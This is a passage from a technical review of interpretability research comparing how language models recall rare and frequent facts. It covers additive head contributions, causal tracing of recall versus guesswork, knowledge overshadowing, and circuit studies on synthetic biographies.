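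In their weight-grafting experiments, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one set of models on facts about real actors and another on facts about invented ones, and were surprised by how similar the results were. The models couldn't have developed components for the invented actors before fine-tuning, but they could still learn to retrieve the new facts late in the network. This counts against the idea that late, fact-specific recall is available only for names already familiar from pretraining. Every fact had the same number of training examples, so the experiments don't show how often a fact must occur to be recalled this way.

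## Building an answer from general cues

A model can give the right answer without a stored link between the subject and that answer. The words "plays the sport of" narrow the possibilities to a few dozen, and a Korean-sounding name makes some nationalities more likely than others. According to the assembly account, models recall rare facts by adding up such cues. But models also add up separate contributions when they recall very well-known facts, so addition alone doesn't show that a fact is rare.

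### Addition in the recall of well-known facts

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts for ten relations by hand, and kept only facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens, where it usually ranked first. Most of the subjects are famous, such as Michael Jordan, the Eiffel Tower and Stephen Hawking.

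The researchers describe recall as additive if several components each raise the right answer's logit, the components favour different sets of words, and the right answer gains most from the sum. In their toy example, a network could test whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if it is divisible by 2, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. A positive total means "yes", so the answer is "yes" for 12, which totals 0.5, and "no" for 9, which totals −0.5. Neither test is enough alone. Two identical tests for divisibility by 6 wouldn't count as additive, because they would only make the network more confident.

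For factual recall, the two tests correspond to the subject and the relation. The Colosseum is associated with Italy, Rome and ruins, while "is in the country of" fits Italy, Spain and Egypt. Italy belongs to both sets. To find out which components promote which set, Chughtai and colleagues split each attention head's direct contribution to a logit by the token it came from. A head at the final position $i$ adds

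$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV})\cdot w$$

to the logit of the word whose unembedding column is $w$, and each term in the sum belongs to one source position $j$. Adding up the terms for the subject's tokens and, separately, those for the relation's tokens gives two numbers per head. If the subject's number is on average more than ten times the relation's, the head counts as a subject head for that relation. If the ratio goes the other way, it is a relation head. The remaining heads are mixed. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

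Subject heads promote attributes associated with the subject, almost regardless of the question. One head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for basketball players but not other sports for other athletes. Subject heads promote "basketball" even for the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where the sport is irrelevant.

Relation heads promote many possible answers, and the subject hardly affects which ones. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from a prompt about a different athlete, average performance on the sports prompts didn't fall. Taken together, the MLPs at the final position also raise the logits of many sports without favouring the right one.

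Mixed heads use both the subject's name and the relation words. For Michael Jordan, one mixed head adds about 1.43 to the logit of "basketball", with 0.40 coming from his name and 1.03 from the relation words. The relation words alone add slightly more to "games" than to "basketball", but the contribution from the name puts "basketball" ahead.

The right answer has an advantage in the relation part even though "plays the sport of" fits every athlete. Those words come after the name, so earlier heads can copy information about Jordan to them. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, one head attended only to the relation words but promoted basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Splitting by source position therefore shows where a head picked up its information, which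 may not be where the information originated. Subject and relation heads are probably less distinct in larger models.

The model's ranking of possible answers is also consistent with adding up separate cues. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first, followed by "Albania" and "Rome". The second and third answers each fit one cue, since Albania is a country with no special connection to the Colosseum, and Rome has the connection but isn't a country.

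After excluding several components that lowered the right answer's logit, the researchers found that subject heads supplied 18% of it across the whole dataset, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares are almost even, giving an effective number of contributors (defined in the first section) of about 3.9 out of a possible 4. However, each group contains many components, whose contributions could be less even.

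To check that each group matters, Chughtai and colleagues removed its direct contribution to the logits. They left its effects on other components alone, because later components often compensate when an earlier one disappears. They measured the loss, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability. The loss rose as follows for four of the relations.

| Relation | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
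|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| is a professor at the university of | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

For sports, the loss was 0.68 before any removal, which corresponds to a typical probability of 51% for the correct sport. This probability falls to about 45% without the subject heads and to 2% without the MLPs. The small drop from removing the subject heads may understate how much knowledge of the athlete matters, because mixed heads carry it too. The loss also doesn't distinguish between choosing the wrong sport and choosing a word that isn't a sport. Removing the MLPs probably causes mostly the second error, since they raise all sports about equally.

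More recent models also seem to get the relation largely from words other than the subject. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the attention heads' outputs just before the answer. In three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, the probes were right 90–91% of the time. When the probes could use only the part of each head's output that came from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65% (chance was 20%). Because this result comes from probing, it is weaker evidence than the removals in Pythia.

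### The same sum with a weaker subject

The additive pattern holds for both rare and frequent facts, but they could differ in how much the subject contributes and through which components. A small example with invented logits shows how much the size of that contribution can explain without any change of mechanism.

In a hypothetical example with three sports, the relation adds 2 to the logit of each. If the athlete is famous, the subject adds another 4 to the correct sport's logit. If the athlete is obscure, the subject adds only 0.5, but something about the athlete's name may add 1 more.

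| Athlete | Logit of the right sport | Logit of each other sport | Probability of the right sport among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 | 96% |
| Obscure | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 | 45% |
| Obscure, with a helpful name | 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 | 2 | 69% |

The first figure is $e^6/(e^6 + 2e^2)$, and the others follow in the same way.

The relation adds the same amount to the logits of all three sports, so it doesn't change these percentages, but it raises all three relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose there are 50 other words, each with a logit of 0. The famous athlete's sport now gets 86% of the probability, and removing the relation's contribution cuts this to 51%, a loss of about two fifths. The relation adds the same amount for the obscure athlete without the helpful name, but removing that contribution cuts the probability from 16% to 3%, a loss of about four fifths.

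As in the earlier example of a shared relay, an experimenter could mistake this difference for evidence of two mechanisms. The obscure fact depends more on the relation, but here the assembly account and the shared-mechanism account describe the same network. The accounts differ only if the famous athlete's extra 3.5 logits pass through late components that can't contribute to recall for the obscure athlete.

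### Separating recall from guesswork

Anyone with a similar name would also get the contribution from the helpful name, so it isn't knowledge about the athlete. Saynova and colleagues investigated whether a model's internal activity differs when its answers rely on such cues. They built separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, covering four situations for each, because one model may recall a completion that another guesses.

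The researchers classified each completion by asking three questions. The first was whether the model was completing a fact, with an answer of the right type, such as a place for a question about birthplace. The second was whether the model was confident, which they tested by rewording each prompt and requiring the same answer to be among the three most likely tokens for at least five versions. The third was whether a superficial cue could explain the answer.

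| Group | Subjects | Rule for inclusion | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Real, above 1,000 page views | Confident, correct, no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics | Invented | Confident, one type of cue found | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of": Canada |
| Guesswork | Real, up to 1,000 page views | Right type of answer, but for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia |
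| Generic language modelling | From Wikipedia sentences | Next word isn't a name or number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the": book |

The researchers looked for three types of cue. The first is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell". The second is the wording of the prompt, which they tested by replacing the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and checking whether the answer was still among the ten most likely. The third is a person's name, which they tested by asking the model in which country or city the name is common.

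These filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident completions for invented subjects in which the filters found no cue, and the researchers excluded them. In some of these, the model connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, which is a kind of mistake an associative memory would also make.

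Popularity plays a large part in the sorting. Exact recall requires a popular subject, guesswork requires an unpopular one, and the heuristics group uses invented names to simulate zero popularity. These rules produce clean examples of each group, as intended, but they leave out the case that matters most for the assembly account, an unpopular subject whose fact the model recalls correctly and consistently. Many guesses in the dataset are also wrong, such as the one about Sonar Kollektiv, which comes from Berlin, and the invented subjects have no right answer. The results can therefore show how recall differs from guessing, but not how recall of rare facts differs from recall of frequent ones.

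### Late MLPs at the final position

Saynova and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each group and reported each effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. In GPT-2 XL, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject position, the early site identified in earlier studies. Late states at the final position had the largest effects for guesswork and generic language modelling, while the late peak for exact recall was much smaller. No position stood out for heuristics, though the last subject position mattered more than for generic language modelling. The two Llama models gave similar results.

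The researchers then mixed the three groups of fact completions in about equal numbers. The mixture again showed a peak at the early site, even though two thirds of the prompts came from groups without one. An average over many prompts can point to a mechanism that the model doesn't use for most of them.

Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL also separated the groups. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject or to the other words reduced the completion's probability by roughly these amounts.

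| Group | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

The subject thus still matters for guesses. For heuristics, the near-zero effect combines two opposite effects. When the wording of the prompt suggests the answer, blocking attention to the subject makes the answer more likely, as expected if an unfamiliar name only interferes. Blocking attention to a name that suggests the answer makes that answer less likely, but only slightly, which is surprising because the name is supposed to be the reason for the answer. Perhaps information about the name's apparent origin moves to later words in early layers and reaches the final position from there. The researchers say that these small effects need further analysis.

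The role of MLPs in the last step also varies with the type of prediction. In exact recall, the model's answer is often the top token in attention outputs at the final position, even more often than in the original study of that step. For heuristics and generic text, the answer emerges mainly from MLP outputs at the final position. For guesses, the answer is not often the top token in either attention or MLP outputs. Saynova and colleagues suggest that late MLPs gradually raise its probability, using information about both the subject and the relation.

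That description of guessing is close to the assembly account, but the measurements can be explained without late MLPs that act only when the model guesses. If the MLPs at the final position always promote plausible answers, as they do in Pythia 2.8B, their share of the total will be large whenever the subject contributes little. One of the study's own checks supports this explanation, because the final position had larger effects when the researchers repeated causal tracing with the lowest-probability predictions from each group. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how strongly the model favours its answer.

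The groups also overlap. A small neural network given only a prompt's causal-tracing results identified the prompt's group correctly 72–78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall prompts as heuristics. The pattern for a single prompt is therefore useful but far from conclusive evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Common associations that displace rarer ones

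General cues can also outweigh a fact the model has learned. In the invented example, suppose the obscure athlete plays tennis and the prompt mentions that she is Canadian, which adds 1 to the logit of hockey. The logits are then 3 for hockey, 2.5 for tennis and 2 for the third sport. The model outputs "hockey", which gets 51% of the probability among the three, compared with 31% for tennis. For a famous tennis player, the same cue would lower the probability of tennis only from 96% to 94%.

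*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes errors of this kind as knowledge overshadowing. A common condition in the prompt masks a less common one, so deleting the latter barely changes the output. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

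They measure the effect with a ratio,

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{less common prompt})}{p(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}.$$

If a model gives the common answer on 90% of the prompts it gets right and 45% of those it gets wrong, then $R$ is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, in which examples with the common answer outnumbered the others by ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1. $R$ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this ratio. It also rose as the text shared by the two cases grew longer relative to the words that distinguish them. GPT-4o, a commercial model, showed a similar effect. It gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box no chance of being alive when the question was short, but a 50% chance when the question described the box at length.

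A fact can be overshadowed without being rare. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar artificial dataset. A group might contain five prompts with the same answer and a sixth with another answer, and all six prompts share four of their five tokens. Each prompt is a separate example, so the sixth is no rarer than any one of the others, but its answer is unusual in that context. The same may apply to a well-documented tennis player from a town known for its hockey players. Sorting facts by how often subject and object occur together would miss this, because the count doesn't include competing associations.

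Huang and colleagues tracked overshadowing during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At first, most of the loss comes from prompts with the common answer, so training strengthens that answer on all prompts, and $R$ rises to nearly 1. Once the model gets those prompts right, the exceptions make up a growing share of the remaining loss, and the model starts to learn them. The early phase resembles the stage at which models predict from the relation alone.

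Larger models started overshadowing earlier but also recovered sooner. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that larger models overshadow more, even when trained until the loss stops improving. The two results are hard to reconcile, and it's unclear which applies to ordinary pretraining, where a model rarely sees the same text many times.

A decoding method from Zhang and colleagues shows that overshadowed knowledge can still influence the output. The method runs the model on the prompt with and without the overshadowed words, then subtracts the second set of log-probabilities from the first. In the example with the Canadian tennis player, the overshadowed part is the name. The logits for tennis, hockey and the third sport are 2.5, 3 and 2 with the name, and 2, 3 and 2 without it. The differences are 0.5, 0 and 0, so the method picks tennis. It considers only words that are already fairly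 likely with the full prompt, because otherwise it could pick an absurd word based on a tiny difference.

On one of the researchers' own overshadowing tests, this raised accuracy from 21% to 47% in Llama 2 7B and from 22% to 50% in Mistral 7B, without retraining. In the cases the models newly got right, the less common condition was already pushing the prediction toward the correct answer, but too weakly to change the output. We would expect this from the shared-mechanism account. However, the study measured only outputs, so it can't show which components carried the weaker signal.

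### Words such as "of" and "is"

Most prompts in these experiments end in a word like "of", "in" or "the", which gives almost no information about the subject. In ordinary text, models also often have to predict an informative word right after such a word. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025), in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*, propose that models gather the relevant features from the context at these points. They define function tokens as the 122 most common tokens in a large collection of text. These tokens include punctuation marks and make up 40% of all token occurrences.

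The team ran Gemma 2 9B on about five million tokens and used sparse autoencoders with roughly a million features per layer. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active on that token at least once. In a middle layer, the ten most common tokens were linked to 76% of the features that were ever active, and the full stop alone was linked to 51%.

Frequency explains some of this, because a common token has many more chances to coincide with any feature. Comparing full stops with an equal number of occurrences of rarer words would show how much of the effect frequency doesn't explain. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the same full stops had links to only 23% of the features in layer 9. By the middle layers, attention has had more opportunity to bring information from the surrounding text to the full stop.

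The team also tracked individual features in an instruction-tuned version of the model. With the prompt "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?", a feature for Russia activated at the country's name and again at later function tokens, including the line break at the end of the prompt. When they replaced "Russia" with "UK", a feature for the UK activated instead. In another test, they artificially activated the Russia feature at only the final line break. The model then answered "Russia" when they asked where Mount Fuji is, and "Moscow State University" when they asked it to name a university.

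The Russia feature therefore isn't tied to one answer but combines with whatever the prompt asks for, much as a general context feature should in the assembly account. But Russia is a very common topic, and Zhang, Lin and Li didn't compare frequent facts with rare ones. A feature that is active at "of" also isn't necessarily a general cue, because information about the particular subject may have already reached that token. Testing this would require changing the subject and keeping the rest of the prompt, as Zhang, Lin and Li did with Russia and the UK.

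### Recalling a rare fact and guessing it

Recall here requires a link between the specific subject and the answer. A correct answer doesn't establish that link, and neither does a consistent one, since GPT-2 XL consistently describes Balo Windhair, a non-existent person, as Canadian. Finding a cue doesn't show that the model used it, either. In Saynova and colleagues' audit of CounterFact, the filters found cues for 172 of about 365 facts with unpopular subjects (47%) and 338 of 816 facts with popular ones (41%). The model may well recall the popular facts without relying on the cue.

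Adding noise to the subject of a prompt reveals some guesses. For 22 of the CounterFact prompts, noise made GPT-2 XL's correct answer more likely, so the model evidently didn't need the subject. Some of these prompts were about religious affiliation, and their answer was always "Islam". However, noise destroys the cues in a name along with any knowledge of the person, so this test can't detect guesses that depend on the name.

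A stricter test would replace the real subject with several invented ones that offer the same cues, such as names of the same apparent origin, and measure how much the right answer's logit falls:

$$\Delta = \ell(a \mid s, r) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell(a \mid s_k, r).$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit of the right answer $a$, $s$ is the real subject, $r$ is the relation and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are the invented subjects. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the answer is a guess. The right sport has a logit of 3.5 for the obscure athlete with the helpful name and would have 3 for an invented athlete with a similar name, so $\Delta$ is 0.5. Recall therefore contributes to the answer, but the general cues alone would still put the same sport first, with 58% of the probability among the three sports instead of 69%.

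Guesses can also make up most of a model's correct answers about rare facts. Suppose a model has stored 80 of 100 frequent facts and 10 of 100 rare ones, recalls every stored fact, and guesses the others correctly 30% of the time. It will answer 86 of the frequent facts correctly, 6 of them (7%) by guessing, and 37 of the rare facts, 27 of them (73%) by guessing. An experimenter who keeps only the correct answers would then be comparing frequent facts that the model mostly recalled with rare facts that it mostly guessed.

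## Studies that compare frequent and rare facts directly

A fair comparison of frequent and rare facts requires sorting them by frequency, checking that the model really recalls the rare ones, and intervening on the same components for both. Several studies do part of this, but the full hypothesis still depends on combining partial findings from separate studies.

### Correct answers and errors by popularity

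Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata facts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They separated the correct answers from the errors, then divided the errors by how much each one depended on the subject. To measure this dependence, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

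$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t \log\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t \log\frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M_t = \frac{P_t + Q_t}{2}.$$

This is zero if blocking changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions move apart.

An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers. The researchers give the example of "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, since the model links Obama strongly with Chicago, though not as his birthplace. All other errors are unassociated, such as "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a name the model has no information about.

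The researchers also sorted the subjects into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views. The answers from Llama 3 8B divided as follows.

| | Least popular bin | Most popular bin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

They then intervened on the usual route from subject to answer. Layer by layer, they corrupted the states at the subject's tokens, blocked attention from the final position to the subject, and corrupted the state at the final position. The interventions affected correct answers and associated errors in the same places and to a similar degree, but affected unassociated errors much less. The attention result is partly circular, since the researchers used attention blocking to label the errors. They point out that the other two interventions don't have this problem.

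The states at the final position also differed. In the early layers, they were nearly the same for all prompts, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 within each group. By layer 25, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. When little information arrives from the subject, the final state apparently stays close to what the prompt's wording alone produces. The model also spreads its probability over more answers. This resembles the reliance on general cues in the assembly account, except that here the cues lead to wrong answers.

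Unfamiliar subjects also had slightly shorter vectors: in layers 10 to 15, the subject's vector was about 5% shorter for unassociated errors than for correct answers. This difference should hardly matter by itself, because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. It matters more that attention also carried a smaller contribution from the subject to the final position.

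These results favour the shared-mechanism account, since popular subjects mostly produce a stronger signal along the same route. But in their interventions, Cheang and colleagues compared types of answer rather than levels of popularity. Almost all answers about unpopular subjects were wrong, so the study mainly describes what happens when recall fails.

A better test could use the same data to compare correct answers about the least popular subjects with correct answers about popular ones. If the three bins are equal in size, the least popular one contains about 200 correct answers. The test would first have to exclude guesses. The threshold for an associated error is the average divergence of the correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and some of those may depend very little on the subject.

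Popularity and recall are hard to separate even with access to the model's internals. The researchers trained probes to distinguish correct answers from errors and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random error. When all the errors were unassociated, a probe on the last state of Llama 3 8B scored 0.93, and the subject's page views alone scored 0.87. When all the errors were associated, the probe scored 0.69 and page views scored 0.48, no better than chance. A probe that seems to detect correct recall may therefore largely be detecting that the subject is well known.

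### How early the answer appears

Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, compared models' internal states on questions of differing popularity. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three groups of 50 PopQA questions each, with high, medium and low popularity. A question's popularity was the average of the page views for its subject and its answer. They worded each question in ten ways.

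At every layer, they applied the unembedding and calculated the loss for the right answer. For popular questions, it fell in earlier layers.

A shared mechanism that receives stronger input for popular facts would produce this pattern, because larger contributions from each layer bring the answer to the top in fewer layers. But the averages include questions the model gets wrong, on which it never comes close to the right answer. If the model fails on more of the unpopular questions, their slower average progress may mostly reflect the known gap in accuracy.

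A similar problem affects the paper's most surprising claim, that models answer popular questions less consistently. Bajpai and colleagues measured consistency as the standard deviation of the scores across the ten wordings. With scores of 0 or 1, a model that gets five of the ten wordings right has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a model that gets all ten wrong has a standard deviation of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent. Rare facts will therefore tend to look more stable than frequent ones simply because the model doesn't know them.

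The MLP activations are more relevant to the dedicated relay account. In the middle layers, different wordings of a popular question produced less similar activations than different wordings of an unpopular one. If a popular fact had its own components, one might expect the opposite, since all ten wordings ask for the same fact. Popular questions about different relations also produced more similar activations than unpopular ones did. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a test of this difference gave p = 0.097, which the researchers accept although it misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Neither result is strong evidence, because a few dedicated neurons would barely change a similarity computed over thousands.

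The models also paid less attention to the subject and relation words in popular questions. This seems to conflict with Ferrando and colleagues' finding that extraction heads attend more to familiar names, but the two measurements are quite different. Bajpai and colleagues averaged over all the heads in a layer and counted relation words as well as names, while Ferrando and colleagues examined only the heads that extract answers. Many heads may attend to an obscure name for reasons other than extracting the answer, such as combining the name's tokens.

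Overall, the study leans towards the shared-mechanism account and slightly against dedicated components, but its measurements can't separate weak recall from failed recall.

### Memorised answers against the prompt

One way to avoid this problem is to use facts that models mostly know and test how easily a false statement in the prompt overrides them. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) does this with capital cities. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. The model can answer with the memorised capital or with the city from the prompt. Pairing 248 countries and territories with the capitals of others gave 62,992 prompts.

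The team tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, whose training text is public, and counted how many documents in that text mention each name. They also tested GPT-2 models, using the same counts as an approximation. The models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was frequent. Larger models gave more memorised answers overall, and this tendency appeared first for the most frequent countries, then for rarer ones.

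Such a result needs only a difference in strength. Suppose the false statement adds 4 to the logit of "London", while memory adds 5 to the right capital for a frequent country and 3 for a rare one. Without the false statement, the model recalls both capitals. With it, only the frequent one survives. (These logits are invented.)

Models were also less likely to accept a frequent city in the prompt, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir. Perhaps a well-known capital is so strongly associated with its own country that the model is less likely to link it to another.

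To find out which components promote the memorised answer, the researchers took the memorised city's logit minus the logit of the city in the prompt, and calculated each attention head's direct contribution to this difference on 200 prompts spread evenly over the frequency range. Among the 384 heads in Pythia 1.4B, they found one in layer 15 that consistently promoted the memorised city and another in layer 19 that promoted the city in the prompt. Multiplying the layer 15 head's output by −0.7 made the model give the prompt's city in 88% of all cases and the memorised city in only 4%.

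As in the tests of entity cells, multiplying a component by a negative factor does more than remove it. The experiment therefore shows that this head can override the memorised answer, but not that the model would fail to recall the capital without it. Strengthening the head to bring back memorised answers worked less well.

The head is a plausible relay, but it clearly isn't dedicated to one country, because its weights promote geographic information in general. That fits the shared-mechanism account if the head also works for rare countries. An overall average can't show whether it does, because the memorised answers for rare countries are so few that they could make up nearly all of the remaining 4%.

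In a later replication, *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran the capital-city test on 31 models with 47,299 prompts. For the three rarest tenths of countries, Pythia 1.4B gave the memorised answer 11%, 9% and 15% of the time. Together, these answers made up about 3.5% of all prompts. Reporting the head's effect separately for each frequency group would resolve the question.

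The replication supports the frequency effect in 17 of the 31 models. For this result, the researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between a country's frequency and the share of memorised answers, and a gap of at least 5 percentage points between the rarest and most frequent tenths. Another seven models showed weaker support, and in the remaining seven the effect was absent or slightly reversed. The table gives the share of memorised answers in some of the models.

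| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 74.5% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |

"Base" models have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistant version of Qwen3 14B gave the memorised answer less than 3% of the time in every frequency group, which left hardly any room for a frequency effect. It can recall the capitals, though, and gave the memorised answer 95% of the time when the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Lack of room doesn't explain the base version's results, because its share of memorised answers stayed between 21% and 32% in all ten groups.

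Fouilhé and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that even rarely mentioned countries may have appeared often enough in training, since the Qwen3 models reportedly learned from 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The second is that the frequency measure may be wrong for these models, because it comes from a general word-frequency list and not from their training text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Qwen3 base models reportedly learned from the same amount and still show a strong effect. Model size probably matters too, which would fit the evidence that larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact.

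This fading effect fits the shared-mechanism account, in which the signal from a rare country eventually becomes strong enough. But defenders of the dedicated relay account could say that rare facts also acquire relays after enough repetitions. Also, even the rarest country is not as rare as an obscure sculptor.

Factors unrelated to the stored fact also affect whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers in which Pythia 2.8B gave the prompt's city from 29% to 93%. Many models from other families shifted in the opposite direction. The share of memorised answers therefore isn't a pure measure of how well a model has learned a fact, though comparisons between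 countries are still meaningful if the prompt stays the same.

According to Fouilhé and colleagues, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, by Li, Chen and Tong (2025), found that heads favouring memory and heads favouring the prompt can swap roles when the conflict between memory and prompt changes slightly. A head that acts as a relay in one prompt may therefore do something else in another.

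### Synthetic facts at known frequencies

Researchers can control how often a fact appears in training by inventing the facts. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) continued training four small models on invented biographies of 50,000 people. Each biography gives a birth date, city, university, field of study and employer. Each person has between one and 27 biographies, with different wordings. The researchers call people with one biography low-frequency, those with two to five medium-frequency, and those with more than five high-frequency.

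For each group, they looked for the circuit behind completions such as "lives in the city of". They treated the model as a graph in which heads and MLPs are nodes and each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated the importance of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ as

$$S(e) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}.$$

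The difference $z'_u - z_u$ is how much the output of $u$ would change if the prompt were about another person. The gradient estimates how strongly a change in the input of $v$ affects the loss $L$, which here is low when the model scores the right answer far above the other person's. The researchers averaged the gradient over $m = 5$ points between the embeddings of the other prompt ($z'$) and those of the original ($z$). They then kept enough of the highest-scoring edges to preserve more than 70% of the model's performance. In GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 edges.

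Their most useful experiment for this question swapped circuits between frequency groups in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium. They ran only the circuit found for one group on facts from another, and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. If rare facts had their own mechanism, the rare-fact and frequent-fact circuits should each do best on facts from their own group.

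Ou and colleagues found that the circuit identified from rare facts and the one identified from frequent facts handled frequent facts about equally well, and that both did poorly on rare facts. Performance depended on which facts were tested, and hardly on which circuit was used. They conclude that the circuits are equally capable, and that they do worse on rare facts because the model represents those facts less well.

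Changes during training support this interpretation. At first, the circuits changed quickly, and heads that move information from the subject appeared in the middle and later layers. After epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small and epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits' structure became more stable while performance kept improving. The researchers infer that the model first learns to extract answers and then improves its representations of the subjects in lower layers. If so, what lags for a rare fact would mostly be the representation of its subject, because the components that extract the answer would already be in place.

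The models also learned invented attributes of celebrities more easily than those of invented people. The attributes were new in both cases, but the models already had representations of the celebrities. This again suggests that the representation of the subject limits recall.

The researchers also measured how concentrated the circuits are by converting the edge scores into shares $P(e)$ that sum to 1 and calculating the entropy $H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$. Its exponential, $e^H$, is similar to the effective number of components from the first section. For shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.9, compared with 1.5 for the earlier formula. The entropy fell during training in all four models, so fewer edges came to dominate. Lower entropy for frequent facts would fit the dedicated relay account, but it could equally come from a stronger signal through a shared circuit. The researchers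 plot the frequency groups separately but comment only on the downward trend they share.

Of the studies that compare frequencies, this one supports the shared-mechanism account most clearly. However, it does so only at the level of attention heads and whole MLPs, and its method is poorly suited to finding dedicated components. The researchers selected each circuit using 300 facts, so an edge that mattered for only one fact would get a low average score. Two facts could also use different neurons in the same MLP, and the circuits would look identical.

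Rarity in this experiment also differs somewhat from rarity in ordinary training. GPT-2 Small made 25 passes through the biographies, so it encountered each low-frequency person 25 times, always in the same words, and each of the most frequent people 675 times, in up to 27 versions. The rare facts therefore had less varied wording as well as fewer repetitions. This matters because *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that recall remains tied to the conditions in which a model acquired a fact. Repeating the circuit exchange with rare facts in many wordings would show how much of the gap comes from frequency alone.

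### A frequency threshold for linear recall

Merullo and colleagues asked a different question about frequency: when can a simple linear map replace the model's own route from subject to answer? For the relation "plays the instrument", such a map has the form

$$o \approx W s + b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer and $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. If the map is good, the same $W$ and $b$ turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that predicts "trumpet" and the vector for Cat Stevens into one that predicts "guitar".

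The researchers obtained $W$ by calculating how small changes in $s$ affect $o$ for eight examples of a relation and averaging the resulting matrices. To test the map, they used it to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model predict "guitar", then checked whether the model did so. The map's causality score is the success rate of such edits.

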